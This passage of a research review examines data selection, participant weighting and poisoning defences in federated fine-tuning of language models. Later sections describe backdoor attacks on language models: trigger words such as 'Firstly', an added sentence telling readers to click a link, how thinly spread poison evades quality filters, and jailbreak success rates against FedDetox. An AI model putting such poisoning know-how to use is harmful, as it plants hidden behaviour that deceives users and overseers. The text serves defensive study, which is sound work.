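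5. For each centre that the server picked, the participant that sent it trains on the single example nearest to that centre.

If thirty hospitals each have a group of examples about blood pressure and the centres of those groups fall close together, one example from one hospital represents all thirty groups in that round. In one setting, sending the group centres and the server's choices added 44 bytes to the 12 megabytes of adapter.

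Qin and colleagues tested FedHDS on two instruction collections with models of 1.3 and 3 billion parameters. In Natural Instructions, 738 participants each held a different task. In Dolly, 200 participants shared seven types of task. The test tasks were always new to the model, and the score was Rouge-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer on a scale to 100. These are the results in three of the six settings:

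| Data and model | All data | Random subset | FedHDS | Share FedHDS used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Instructions, 3B | 28.13 | 31.23 | 32.32 | 0.15% |
| Dolly, very uneven split, 1.3B | 30.80 | 32.59 | 33.38 | 0.82% |
| Dolly, more even split, 1.3B | 30.97 | 32.24 | 33.70 | 0.88% |

Over all six settings, FedHDS raised the average from 29.9 to 32.9. The reported gain of 10.72% is therefore relative, and amounts to about three points. (The paper's text credits it to a faster variant, but the published scores give 10.7% for the main version and 10.0% for the variant.)

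A random subset achieved roughly half to three quarters of the gain in these three settings, so much of the benefit comes from training on less data. Qin and colleagues explain that each participant's data cover only a few tasks, and that training on all of that data makes the model overfit. Overfitting matters most when the test tasks are new, so a group of hospitals that wants better answers to the kinds of question already in its data might gain less. FedHDS has the practical advantage of choosing the amount of data itself, whereas Qin and colleagues had to search for the best random share, partly among shares taken from FedHDS's results.

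With the smaller model on Natural Instructions, training on all the data took 201 hours of computing, added up over all participants and rounds, while FedHDS took about 11. Running the model on every example to get the hidden states accounted for 90% of those 11 hours. The faster variant uses the small model GPT-2 for that step and took about 4 hours, a 49-fold reduction from training on all the data. On Dolly, FedHDS and its variant reduced computing time by about 7-fold to 19-fold.

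### Do the maps match?

The experiments do not address a weakness in the server's clustering. Each participant makes its own t-SNE map, where a point's position is meaningful only relative to other points on the same map. Questions about blood pressure might be at (10, −5) on one hospital's map and at (−20, 3) on another's. Qin and colleagues do not describe a step that aligns the maps, so centres that are close together at the server may have little in common.

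Compared with selection inside each participant alone, adding the server's step cut the data by a further factor of three to ten and raised the score in all six settings, by 0.05 to 2.2 points. But training on less data helps anyway, so the server's step may work mostly by thinning out the groups. Picking the same number of centres at random would show whether their positions matter.

*Coordination on a Budget* (2026) uses counts to coordinate coverage across participants in active learning, where the goal is to decide which unlabelled examples are worth labelling. Participants propose centres, each participant counts how many of its own examples a proposal would newly cover, and the server adds up the counts. A proposal that covers 40 examples at one hospital and 30 at another is chosen over one that covers 60 at a third. Those 70 examples then no longer count, so the third hospital's group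 can be chosen next. This gives a rare subject a better chance of eventually being included, if the labelling budget lasts long enough.

### When a cluster consists of bad examples

Qin and colleagues warn that FedHDS may treat low-quality examples as a separate domain and select them. If a hospital has 900 sound examples in three groups and 100 truncated ones in a fourth, taking one example from each group raises the share of bad examples from 10% to 25%. Truncated answers could plausibly form their own group, because FedHDS describes each example by its last token and they all stop mid-sentence. None of the experiments used deliberately added bad data, so it is unclear how often this happens.

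Scattered errors may do less harm, since HDBSCAN normally leaves isolated points outside every cluster. However, it also leaves out good data that is isolated. If only one hospital treats a certain disease, the cluster centre for that disease may have no neighbours at the server, where a cluster needs at least two members. Under the published rules, the server would then never select it, so the method would omit a disease that no other participant covers, even though it is meant to improve coverage.

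The obvious remedy for bad clusters is a quality filter, which Qin and colleagues suggest but do not test. It matters whether the filter runs before or after examples are chosen. Suppose that 40% of the answers in each of ten subjects are wrong and are spread evenly through the subject. Choosing one example per subject and then applying a perfect filter leaves four subjects with no examples, on average, while filtering first leaves good examples in all ten. Filtering first need not take much more compute, because the pass that computes an answer's loss given its question also produces the hidden states.

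Filtering first is also risky, because a single cut-off may remove a whole language or speciality before the coverage step. A compromise would be to group the examples, rank them by quality within each group and keep the best, with a lenient minimum score to reject groups in which every example is bad. This ranks each example against similar ones, but nobody seems to have tested it in collaborative fine-tuning.

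### Weighting participants by what survives

The server can give some participants less influence instead of discarding data. Consider three hospitals with 8,000, 1,000 and 1,000 examples. Averaging by dataset size gives them weights of 80%, 10% and 10%. If a filter keeps 20%, 90% and 90% of their examples, 1,600, 900 and 900 remain, and weighting by these counts gives about 47%, 26.5% and 26.5%. FedHDS weights participants by their number of selected examples.

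Changing the weights is no substitute for removing the bad examples. If the filter is right about which examples are bad, they make up 66% of the original weighted average and still make up 43% with the new weights but no filtering. This is because a weight applies to everything a participant learned, both good and bad.

The number of examples is also a poor measure of how much a model can learn from them. *Fed-GRPO* (2026) measured this in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, where a language model tries several answers and learns from the differences in their rewards. Five participants held problems of different difficulty, and the spread of rewards, which indicates how much there is to learn, differed between them by up to a factor of four in the same round, a difference that averaging by dataset size ignores.

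### Weights from trusted examples

A server with some trusted examples can test each returned adapter on them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine*, do this with about five clinical notes. If participant k has nₖ examples and its model has loss ℓₖ on the notes, its weight is proportional to

nₖ exp(−ℓₖ)

For the three hospitals above, losses of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.7 would change the weights from 80%, 10% and 10% to about 75%, 12.5% and 12.5%. The first hospital's loss would have to be 1.5 higher than the others' to bring its weight down to 47%. These figures assume that the loss is averaged over tokens, which the paper doesn't make clear. If the loss is summed over a 100-token output, a gap of 0.3 per token becomes 30, and the first hospital's weight falls to practically zero.

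Li, Chen and colleagues tested the rule by training language models with eight billion parameters to find medical terms and the relations between them in clinical text. The rule beat size-weighted averaging on all four tests with data from two hospitals and on four of six with data from three, where it lost the other two narrowly (in one case by 0.803 to 0.809). The gains were small, and the researchers did not deliberately add bad data. The pseudocode computes the new weights but then averages by dataset size, so anyone rebuilding the method should check that the new weights affect the average.

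*FedVG* (Devkota, Thrasher and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to participants whose models need less change to do well on the trusted data. For each returned model, it computes the gradient of the loss on that data, averages the gradient's norm over the layers, and makes the participant's weight inversely proportional to this average. Three participants with average norms of 4, 2 and 2 get weights of 20%, 40% and 40%, regardless of the sizes of their datasets.

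Devkota and colleagues tested FedVG only on image classification, so it is unknown whether gradient norms would work as well for adapters and long answers. FedVG helped mainly when participants held very different mixtures of classes, and its advantage over plain averaging was statistically significant only in the most uneven split. The trusted images did not have to come from the training collection. In the most uneven split, accuracy was 53.58% with trusted images from that collection, and 53.85% and 52.62% with trusted images from two others. Devkota and colleagues also warn that the rule may favour participants whose data happen to resemble the trusted set.

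### Estimating each participant's contribution

Testing each model separately ignores what it adds to the others. The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, takes this into account. Imagine the K participants joining one at a time, in every possible order. If v(S) is the performance of a model built from the group S, the value of participant k is

(1/K!) Σ [v(those before k, plus k) − v(those before k)]

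with the sum running over all the orders. Suppose hospitals A and B hold the same data, which improves accuracy by 0.10, and hospital C holds different data, which adds 0.06. Whichever of A and B joins first contributes 0.10 and the other contributes nothing, so each has a value of 0.05. C has a value of 0.06. Used as weights, these values come to about 31%, 31% and 38%.

Leave-one-out takes less computation. It removes one participant and measures how much performance falls. In this example, removing either A or B changes nothing because the other has the same data, so both score zero and C would get all the weight. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) also objects that the method overlooks interactions between participants' datasets.

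Computing exact Shapley values requires training a model for every subset of participants, or more than a million models for twenty hospitals. *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Pejo, Biczok and colleagues, 2025) describes several shortcuts. The server can combine the updates it already has instead of training new models. GTG-Shapley also samples only some of the orders in which participants could be added, and skips rounds in which the shared model hardly improved. Another shortcut scores each participant by comparing the direction of its update with that of the average update. This needs no trusted data but gives unusual participants low scores.

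The estimates are not very stable. Pejo and colleagues found that changing the server's averaging method can substantially change the scores, even when everyone is honest. *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) points out that training and sampling also add randomness. For language models, every combination also requires another run over the trusted questions. *Ten Challenging Problems in Federated Foundation Models* (2025) lists leave-one-out and Shapley values as options for large pretrained models, but as a survey it provides little evidence that weights based on them would improve fine-tuning.

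### Merging rules that resolve conflicts

Merging rules can also set influence separately for each parameter. If three participants' updates change a parameter by +0.3, +0.2 and −0.4, plain averaging gives about +0.03. TIES totals the positive and negative changes separately and averages only those on the side with the larger total. Here the positive changes total 0.5 and the negative change is 0.4 in size, so the result is +0.25 and the third participant has no influence on that parameter. In a merge of three language models, *Souper-Model* (2025) found such two-against-one conflicts in 53% of the active parameters.

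Fan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *FedProxy*, extend TIES by giving more weight to participants whose updates resemble the others' and removing more of the unusual updates. They tested it on language models with eight participants, each holding a different public dataset. Four datasets contained questions and four contained language tasks such as judging sentiment. The table shows average accuracy:

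| Merging rule | Llama 2 7B, questions | Llama 2 7B, language tasks | Mistral 7B, questions | Mistral 7B, language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.607 | 0.755 | 0.662 | 0.826 |
| TIES | 0.591 | 0.801 | 0.654 | 0.855 |
| FedProxy | 0.601 | 0.794 | 0.664 | 0.858 |

Both rules helped on the language tasks, but on the questions TIES did worse than plain averaging and FedProxy at best roughly matched it. Ordinary TIES already achieved most of FedProxy's overall gain. The datasets had no planted errors, so these results are about conflicts between tasks. Merging doesn't reveal whether the losing side was wrong, and if most participants share a fault, the merged model keeps it.

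FedProxy's weighting heavily penalizes a participant that is merely different. Each participant's weight is proportional to the exponential of its summed similarity to the others. If seven of eight participants have pairwise similarities of 0.5 and the eighth has a similarity of zero to all of them, the eighth gets 0.7% of the weight instead of an equal share of 12.5%. Oddly, the printed formula uses absolute values, so if the eighth participant's update pointed the opposite way, with a similarity of −0.5 to each of the others, it would get the full 12.5%.

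### Paying for good data

If participants share the revenue from a model, they can use the same scores to divide it. Paying per example rewards the hospital for all 8,000 of its records, though most are bad, and gives it no reason to correct them because its payment would stay the same. Paying per surviving example would reward corrections, as long as the hospital reports honestly.

Pang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-quality Participation From Federated Learning Agents*, study the training of classifiers and design payments that depend on more than the number of examples. The server announces the payment rule, and each participant then decides how much effort to put into improving its data, given what that effort costs. Payments depend on a score that compares participants' models on reference data held by the server. Pang and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists,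 in which no participant gains by changing only their own effort.

What they reward, however, is data whose mixture of classes resembles a reference mixture. They measure the distance between the two as

δ = ½ Σ |participant's share of class i − reference share of class i|

If the reference is half common and half rare diseases, a hospital whose records are 90% rare diseases has δ = ½(0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4, even if every record is correct. It can lower δ only by collecting more of the common cases that other hospitals already have. A lower δ may make training converge faster, but δ is a poor basis for deciding how much to pay a specialist hospital.

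### Unusual data or bad data?

Most of these rules can treat unusual data as bad. Li, Chen and colleagues describe their method as reducing the weight of "noisy or non-representative updates", treating the two alike. Suppose there are ten hospitals of equal size, nine working in English and one in Spanish, and the server has only English trusted examples. If the English hospitals' models have a loss of 1 on those examples and the Spanish hospital's model has a loss of 2, the loss-based rule above cuts the Spanish hospital's weight from 10% to about 4%. An English hospital with swapped answers and a loss of 2 would get the same weight.

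In *Assessing the Impacts of Imperfect Datasets on Client Selections in Federated Learning*, Tsai, Yen and Chen (2026) trained image classifiers with 100 participants. Excluding the affected participants lowered accuracy when 10% had images from only a few classes, but raised it when 80% had systematically wrong labels. Their proposed quality score, accuracy on the server's test images, falls in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. Their selection rule gives priority to quality when scores vary widely, because wrong labels teach the model nothing useful. This is reasonable if wrong labels are the main problem, but otherwise the rule excludes participants it should keep.

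Other work suggests that excluding unusual participants has drawbacks. *Diversity-Aware Client Selection for Communication Efficient Federated Learning* (2026) let only 15% of participants train in each round and found that models generalised better when the selection was diverse and balanced than when it was biased. For language models, *Optimizing Multilingual LLMs via Federated Learning* (2026) found that federated fine-tuning spread the gains more evenly across languages, although average quality was lower than with training on pooled data. A rule that repeatedly reduces the weight of smaller languages could make the gains less even again.

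The server could avoid much of this by fixing each language's total share in advance and comparing participants only within a language. The comparison fails for the only Spanish hospital, which has no peers. The server could instead test the shared model on trusted Spanish examples before and after adding the hospital's adapter. Good Spanish data should lower the loss on those examples, while data with swapped answers probably would not, even if both adapters look unusual next to the English ones.

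## Finding poisoned and harmful examples held by honest participants

A quality filter is designed to catch answers that are wrong, broken or off the subject, and a poisoned example may have none of these faults. In the attack researchers most often use for testing, the attacker inserts a trigger into a real question and adds a sentence to the correct answer telling the reader to click a link. Suppose the correct answer has 60 tokens, each of which gains 1.2 from the question, and the added sentence has 8 tokens that gain nothing. The addition lowers the IRA score per token from 1.20 to 72/68, or 1.06. A cut-off strict enough to reject this example would also reject many sound ones.

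Scoring the data again during training, as FedDQC does, could even help such examples get selected. Once the model has learned the backdoor, the trigger makes the added sentence predictable, which raises the example's score. Trusted examples don't solve the problem either, because they contain no trigger and the poisoned example mostly teaches a correct answer, so its gradient looks useful.

Harmful examples pass for a simpler reason, which is that a measure of how well an answer fits its question doesn't capture whether the model should have refused. A clear and complete reply to a request for help with a crime therefore scores highly.

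### How little poison is enough

*ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied honest participants who had unknowingly collected poisoned examples. (Its lead author, Haodong Zhao, is not the Zhao of *CLUES*.) When every participant had the same share of poisoned examples, the shared model began to show backdoor behaviour at about 2%, or 20 examples for a hospital with 1,000, and the effect was pronounced near 10%.

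A companion study, *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026), found an even steeper rise in attack success when fine-tuning two seven-billion-parameter models on factual questions with ten participants. The attack success rate passed 70% with 2% poisoned data and levelled off near 95% from 6%. Accuracy on ordinary questions hardly fell, so a normal test would not have revealed the problem.

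They also tried poisoning only some of the datasets, at 10% of each affected one. The attack worked less than 1% of the time when one participant in ten was affected, and more than 60% of the time when four were. Four participants at 10% hold twice as much poison as ten participants at 2% but did no more damage, so thinly spread poison seems to be at least as dangerous as concentrated poison.

Averaging explains this fairly well. Poisoned examples all push the model towards the same behaviour, while much of the rest of each update varies from one participant to the next. Suppose each of ten updates has random variation of size 1, and four of them also have a component of size 1 in the backdoor direction. After averaging, the backdoor component is 0.4 and the random variation is about 0.32. The companion study measures this effect with a signal-to-noise ratio, which divides the squared length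 of the shared update along the backdoor direction by the squared length of the rest of the update.

The ratio rises quickly in early training, peaks and then falls. Once the model has learned the backdoor, its loss on poisoned examples is close to zero, so they produce almost no gradient and the affected participants' updates look like everyone else's. An operator who compares adapters only in late rounds would therefore see little difference between them. The operator can't use the ratio to detect poison, because computing it requires knowing which participants hold poisoned examples.

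Searching for strange words won't reliably find poisoned examples either, because ordinary words can also be triggers. At a 10% poisoning rate, the word "Firstly" worked as well as nonsense tokens. Attacks succeeded between 94% and just under 100% of the time with "Firstly", and between 93% and 98% of the time with the nonsense tokens.

### A pooled-data filter run by each participant

Each participant could run a filter that already works on pooled data. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) presents one called GraCeFul. It computes each example's gradient at the model's output layer, applies a frequency transform, compresses the result to 32 numbers and divides the examples into two clusters. It then discards the smaller cluster, on the assumption that an attacker poisons only a small part of the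 data to avoid notice.

GraCeFul works well when one party holds all the data. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GraCeFul caught 88.53% of the examples with nonsense triggers in WebQA, a collection of short factual questions, and flagged no clean ones. The resulting model never gave the attacker's output.

The ProtegoFed study divided WebQA evenly among ten participants, with 10% of each participant's examples poisoned, and had each participant run GraCeFul alone. Recall is the share of poisoned examples that the filter finds. The last column is calculated from recall and the published F1 scores, which combine recall with precision.

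| Model and trigger | Attack success, no filter | Attack success, GraCeFul | Recall | Poison among flagged examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, nonsense tokens | 99.80% | 86.27% | 48.82% | 14% |
| Llama 2, fixed sentence | 98.92% | 91.68% | 47.36% | 14% |
| Vicuna, nonsense tokens | 95.92% | 40.45% | 65.88% | 36% |
| Vicuna, fixed sentence | 91.24% | 22.00% | 79.12% | 63% |

The filter in the first row is only modestly better than random flagging. To find 49% of the poison with 14% precision, it must have flagged about 36% of all the data, and flagging that much at random would have found about 36% of the poison.

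Each participant has too few examples to form clear clusters. GraCeFul always splits the data into two clusters, so if the clearest split in a small dataset is between two kinds of ordinary question, it discards the rarer kind and keeps the poison. Zhao, Hu and colleagues plotted individual participants' data and found one participant where the filter detected none of the poison and another where it flagged a lot of clean data.

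### How ProtegoFed works

ProtegoFed lets participants correct their clusters with information from the others. It runs once, before training:

1. Each participant computes the gradient of every example for one small adapter matrix, a B matrix in the last layer. In Llama 2 7B this matrix has 16,384 entries.
2. It applies a frequency transform to each gradient.
3. It compresses each result to two numbers with UMAP, a method similar to t-SNE, and clusters the examples.
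4. It averages the uncompressed results over its largest cluster and sends this average, the cluster's centre, to the server.
5. The server clusters the centres from all participants, averages those in the largest group and sends the result back as a global centre.
6. Each participant adds the global centre to its own data as if it were one more example, repeats step 3, and trains only on the examples in the cluster where the global centre ends up.

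Suppose a hospital has 200 examples and 140 are poisoned. The poisoned examples form its largest cluster, so the hospital sends that cluster's centre to the server. If most other hospitals send centres of clean data, the server excludes the poisoned centre. The global centre then falls among the hospital's 60 clean examples, so the hospital keeps those and removes the other 140.

Sending uncompressed centres avoids the weakness of FedHDS, where participants send positions on maps that don't match. Each centre doesn't correspond to any single example, but it still contains some information about the data.

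In step 3, each participant clusters its examples twice, once into exactly two groups and once with HDBSCAN, and keeps the result with the higher silhouette score. A point's silhouette is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, where a is its average distance to its own cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. With a = 1 and b = 4, it is 0.75. If both clusterings score below 0.4 and the lower score is below 0.2, the participant treats all its data as clean. This rule, which GraCeFul lacks, matters for hospitals without any poison.

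The abstract of *ProtegoFed* promises to "purify" poisoned examples as well as remove them, but the method it describes only removes them.

### Does the frequency transform matter?

The discrete cosine transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of slow and fast waves. For two numbers (a, b), the slow part is (a + b)/√2 and the fast part is (a − b)/√2, so (3, 3) becomes (4.24, 0) and (3, −3) becomes (0, 4.24). For a gradient matrix g, the transform is

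ĝ = C g Dᵀ

where C and D are fixed matrices of cosine values that treat the columns and rows in the same way.

The argument for using it is that a backdoor, which maps many different inputs to one output, is a simpler rule than giving each question its own answer. Earlier work found that models learn such rules faster and that these rules show up mainly at low frequencies. But those frequencies describe how the output varies as the input changes, whereas ProtegoFed computes frequencies across the positions in a weight matrix, and the order of those positions is largely arbitrary.

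As printed, ProtegoFed's transform should also make no difference to distance-based clustering, apart from random variation. C and D only rotate the data, so the transform preserves every distance and angle between gradients, and the printed formulas keep all the transformed values. GraCeFul keeps only the lowest 1/64 of its transformed values, which can change the clusters. Zhao and colleagues do not report a run of ProtegoFed without the transform.

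A simpler explanation for the separation is that every poisoned example teaches the model to write the same added sentence, so their gradients share a large component. This would also explain why the last layer works best, since it is close to the output. On WebQA, detection using the last-layer B matrix caught all the poisoned examples, compared with 82% using one in a middle layer and only 28% using one in the first layer, the layer *CLUES* uses for quality scores.

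Clustering on the neighbouring A matrix found 37%, with a precision of about 8%, which is no better than chance. B starts at zero, and because the model computes with W + BA, the gradient for A is exactly zero as long as B is. Before training, A therefore provides nothing to cluster, so a reimplementation needs to use B. Zhao and colleagues instead attribute A's poor result to its random starting values.

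### What ProtegoFed achieved

The main tests used four question-answering datasets, divided evenly among 25 participants, with 10% of each participant's examples poisoned. The triggers were nonsense tokens, a fixed sentence, words in two different parts of the input, and a biblical writing style. Training ran for 100 rounds. Each range below covers the four triggers.

| Collection | Attack success, no filter | Attack success, GraCeFul | Attack success, ProtegoFed | ProtegoFed recall | ProtegoFed F1 |
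|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 21–98% | 30–80% | 0% | 92–100% | 83–100% |
| FreebaseQA | 48–100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 96–100% |
| CoQA | 97–100% | 1–94% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| NQ | 99–100% | 1–20% | 0% | 99–100% | 94–98% |

(For the two-part trigger on WebQA, the paper's text gives a recall of 99.08% and its table gives 92.00%.)

Rules that discard unusual updates at the server helped little here because every participant was affected. Krum, one of these rules, left the attack success rate above 90% in 12 of the 16 tests.

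The GraCeFul results also show why a filter has to find nearly all the poisoned examples. With the biblical trigger, GraCeFul missed 81 of the 500 poisoned examples in CoQA and 88 of the 500 in NQ, which left both datasets about 2% poisoned. Attack success after filtering was 93.78% on CoQA and 10.35% on NQ, so 2% can be enough for an attack to succeed, but the effect depends heavily on the data.

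Accuracy on ordinary questions was higher with ProtegoFed than with no defence in nine of the sixteen tests and lower in seven, by about one point at most. On collections without poison, the filter lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 0.9 points. Filtering took about 13 seconds, or roughly 1% of training time, and training then finished sooner because it used less data.

The method also reduced the attack success rate to zero on FreebaseQA with nine models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. Its recall was at least 94.8% for all of them, but its precision varied. With the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, nearly half of the examples the method flagged were clean.

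### Uneven poison and the majority assumption

Precision also fell when participants held different amounts of poison. In the hardest standard test, where some participants had mostly poisoned data, average recall was 99.42% and attack success was zero, but average F1 fell to 82.53. On NQ, F1 was 67.87, so nearly half of the removed examples were clean. Without the server's correction, recall in this test was only about 50%, so exchanging centres helps.

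The method relies on clean centres forming the largest group at the server, though Zhao and colleagues describe the requirement as clean data being predominant. In one test, 40% of participants had 10% poison and the other 60% had 70% poison, with the 60% split equally between two attackers who used different triggers and outputs. The two sets of poisoned centres did not merge, so the clean centres were still the largest group, and recall was 98.76%. If all the poison had come from one attacker, the poisoned centres would probably have formed the largest group, and the participants would have discarded their clean data.

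The method is designed for participants who all run the filter and report their centres honestly, but it tolerates some who don't. Zhao and colleagues had up to 40% of participants skip the filter and send poisoned centres, and the honest participants still found at least 99.49% of their own poison. The filter can't remove the poison that the dishonest participants train on, so the server needs a separate defence against their updates.

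The experiments don't include specialist hospitals like those that caused trouble for earlier methods. Each test drew all the participants' data from one collection, so clean examples resembled one another. HDBSCAN can find several clusters, but step 6 keeps only the one with the global centre. A hospital's sound records in English and Spanish might form two clusters, in which case step 6 would discard one of them.

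The test answers are also short. When the correct answer is a three-token name, a sentence about a link makes up most of what the model learns from the example. In a 300-token clinical answer, that sentence would be a small part, and the poisoned gradients might no longer stand out. Every main test also uses the same link. When Zhao and colleagues paired one trigger with four different outputs, recall fell to 62%. But that attack worked less than 1% of the time even without a defence, so the test is weak evidence of how well the filter detects varied poison that does work.

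### Scoring each example without clusters

*GradSentry*, from the same research group, avoids clusters altogether. It takes the singular values of each example's gradient at the output layer, which measure how strongly the gradient acts in each of its main directions. After dividing the 16 largest by their sum to get shares p₁ to p₁₆, it computes their normalised entropy:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₁₆ log p₁₆) / log 16

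The entropy H is close to 0 if one direction dominates and equals 1 if all sixteen are equally strong. Examples with high entropy count as poisoned. The cut-off is the dip between the two peaks in the distribution of scores, or 0.7 if there is no clear dip.

On pooled data, Zhao and colleagues' method found all the poisoned examples in 16 tests, and again in further tests with poison shares from 1% to 90%. However, about 44% of the examples it flagged on WebQA were clean. Scoring takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example. The method could suit a participant with little data or mostly bad data, but nobody has tested it in federated training.

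The score may partly measure answer length. The gradient at the output layer is a sum with one term per token, so an answer with three tokens has at most three non-zero singular values and an entropy of at most 0.40, while one with twelve tokens can reach 0.90. If the loss covers only the answer, a clean answer of six tokens or fewer cannot pass the 0.7 threshold, but the sentence added to a poisoned answer easily lifts it above that. A hospital whose sound answers are all long could see many false alarms. Comparing the method with a simple length filter would show how much of its success comes from detecting poison rather than length.

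### Screening harmful requests on the device

*FedDetox* uses a safety classifier to find ordinary harmful text, which has no trigger or shared output and which none of these filters is meant to catch. The classifier is MobileBERT, a 25-million-parameter model small enough for a phone. It learns from Llama Guard 3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model that labels text as safe or unsafe.

The student learned from about 14,000 prompts, 40% of them harmful. Its training objective combines two losses. One compares the student's probabilities with the teacher's, so the student learns the teacher's confidence as well as its labels. The other compares the student's answers with the true labels, which corrects for harmful prompts that the teacher missed.

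Each participant runs the finished classifier on its own prompts. If the estimated probability that a prompt is unsafe exceeds a threshold, the participant builds a training pair in which a standard refusal is the preferred response and the original response is the rejected one. It then trains with direct preference optimisation, or DPO, whose loss for one pair is

−log σ(β [log p(preferred)/p₀(preferred) − log p(rejected)/p₀(rejected)])

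Here p is the probability under the model being trained, p₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, β sets how strongly the loss reacts, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The two models are identical at the start, so the loss is log 2, or 0.69. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.31 if training raises the log probability of the refusal by 5 and lowers that of the harmful reply by 5.

The experiment fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. In each of 100 rounds, two of the ten participants trained the model. About 40% of the 16,000 prompts were harmful. Some of the harmful data came from a public preference dataset with the preferred and rejected responses swapped, so the model was trained to imitate the harmful response. This is a harsher test than angry emails on someone's phone would be. The table shows percentages, and its clean-data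 baseline is a model trained only on the harmless data.

| Test | Original model | Clean-data baseline | Mixed data, no filter | FedDetox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests, attack success | 10.8 | – | 30.8 | 14.0 |
| Role-play jailbreaks, attack success | 83.56 | – | 78.51 | 74.80 |
| Automatically refined jailbreaks, attack success | 67.0 | – | 77.0 | 61.0 |
| Unsafe prompts answered in full | 24.0 | – | 44.0 | 25.0 |
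| Safe prompts refused | 7.2 | – | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 46.9 | 45.8 | 33.9 | 38.9 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 59.6 | 60.0 | 57.9 | 59.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 60.7 | 56.8 | 53.5 | 55.4 |

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. FedDetox undid most of the damage on direct requests, but role-play jailbreaks still worked about three times in four. The refined jailbreaks started from only 100 questions, so the difference between 61% and the original model's 67% is six questions and could easily be chance.

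*FedDetox* describes the loss of general ability as minimal, which fits the results on MMLU and GSM8K but not TruthfulQA. Harmful data lowered the TruthfulQA score to 11.9 points below the clean-data baseline, and the filter recovered only 5.0 of those points.

A second experiment started from the version of the model without safety training, which complied with 62.8% of direct harmful requests. Training on the mixed data lowered that figure to 58.7%, while FedDetox lowered it to 15.8%. The refusal pairs can therefore teach a model to refuse, as well as preserve refusal behavior it has already learned.

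### Delete or replace?

FedDetox also tested having participants delete flagged examples without replacing them. This lowered attack success on direct requests from 30.8% with no filter to 25.6%, whereas replacement lowered it to 14.0%.

*FedDetox* attributes the gap to a "knowledge void" left by deletion, because the model sees no examples of what to refuse. Harmful examples that the classifier misses may also explain part of the gap. The classifier reads only the prompt, so it misses harmful replies to innocent-looking questions, and *FedDetox* reports no accuracy figures for it. Replacement would partly make up for these misses by adding thousands of refusals.

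A useful comparison would be to delete the flagged examples and add the same number of public harmful prompts paired with refusals. If that worked equally well, the server could supply the refusals, and participants would not have to build training pairs from private text.

Training on good examples can also hide a problem without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code, which made it misbehave more widely, and then on 10,000 helpful and harmless examples. The model passed the standard tests almost perfectly but still sometimes misbehaved when prompts resembled the insecure-code data. FedDetox replaces examples before training, so this result doesn't directly apply to it. But harmful examples that its classifier misses are mixed with the refusals, and standard jailbreak tests might not reveal what the model learned from them.

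### False alarms in medicine and security

When the classifier flags a good example by mistake, replacing its answer with a refusal does more harm than deleting the example. Suppose a hospital's data includes a question about how much paracetamol damages the liver, with a doctor's correct answer. If the classifier flags this example, deletion loses one good example, while replacement trains the model to refuse the question and makes the doctor's answer less probable.

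When harmful text is rare, even a classifier with a low error rate can flag more legitimate records than harmful ones. If 10 of 1,000 toxicology records are harmful, a classifier that catches all 10 but also flags 5% of the rest would flag about 60 records, of which about 50 are legitimate. In the FedDetox data, where 40% of the prompts are harmful, the same classifier would flag 430 of every 1,000 prompts, and only 30 of those would be legitimate.

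Security firms face a similar problem. *FedDetox* gives a developer debugging vulnerable code as an example of how harmful content gets into private data, but a model meant to help with security needs such examples. The final model's refusal rate of 5.6% on a general set of safe prompts is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how often the classifier flags medical or security records.

A specialist participant could use two thresholds, replacing only examples that are almost certainly harmful and deleting or reviewing the uncertain ones. In the toxicology example, a doctor would have to read 60 records, which would never leave the hospital. The participant would need to test both thresholds on legitimate text from its speciality before using them.

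### When an example looks harmless on its own

A classifier can also score each example reasonably and still miss the combined effect of training on them. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoned data that has little effect on its own can create a backdoor once clean data is added.

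Clarke and colleagues did not test federated training, but their result may matter a great deal there because participants keep their data separate while the model learns from all of it. A hospital might fine-tune a copy of the model on its own records, find nothing wrong with the copy, and still help plant a backdoor in the shared model because other hospitals supply the clean data. An operator also could not assume that adding honest participants would dilute one participant's poison enough to make it harmless.

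Filters that judge examples by their effect on a participant's own model are the most vulnerable. ProtegoFed compares gradients before training, so it might detect such examples. Its server also receives a centre from every participant, but a participant whose data are all poisoned has no clean cluster for the global centre to join, and the published tests don't cover that case. Checking each dataset separately is therefore not enough to show that the combined data are safe. The operator also has to test the shared model, using both general prompts and prompts that resemble each participant's data.

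## Guarding against participants who supply bad data on purpose

A dishonest participant can skip any filter that runs on its own machines, make up the quality scores it reports and exaggerate how many examples it has. Suppose nine hospitals each report 1,000 examples and a tenth falsely reports 9,000. The standard average gives the tenth hospital half the weight. Weighting all ten equally would limit it to 10%, but would also underweight any hospital that really has more data.

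The server's operator can still compare the returned adapters and leave some out, test the combined model, or retrain it until it behaves acceptably. But ordinary tests easily miss a backdoor. *IndexGuard* (Dogani, İşler and Laoutaris, 2026) reports an attack in which two of ten participants each poisoned 5% of their data. The attack success rate quickly approached 100%, while accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed stable.

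### Harmful answers that look like helpful ones

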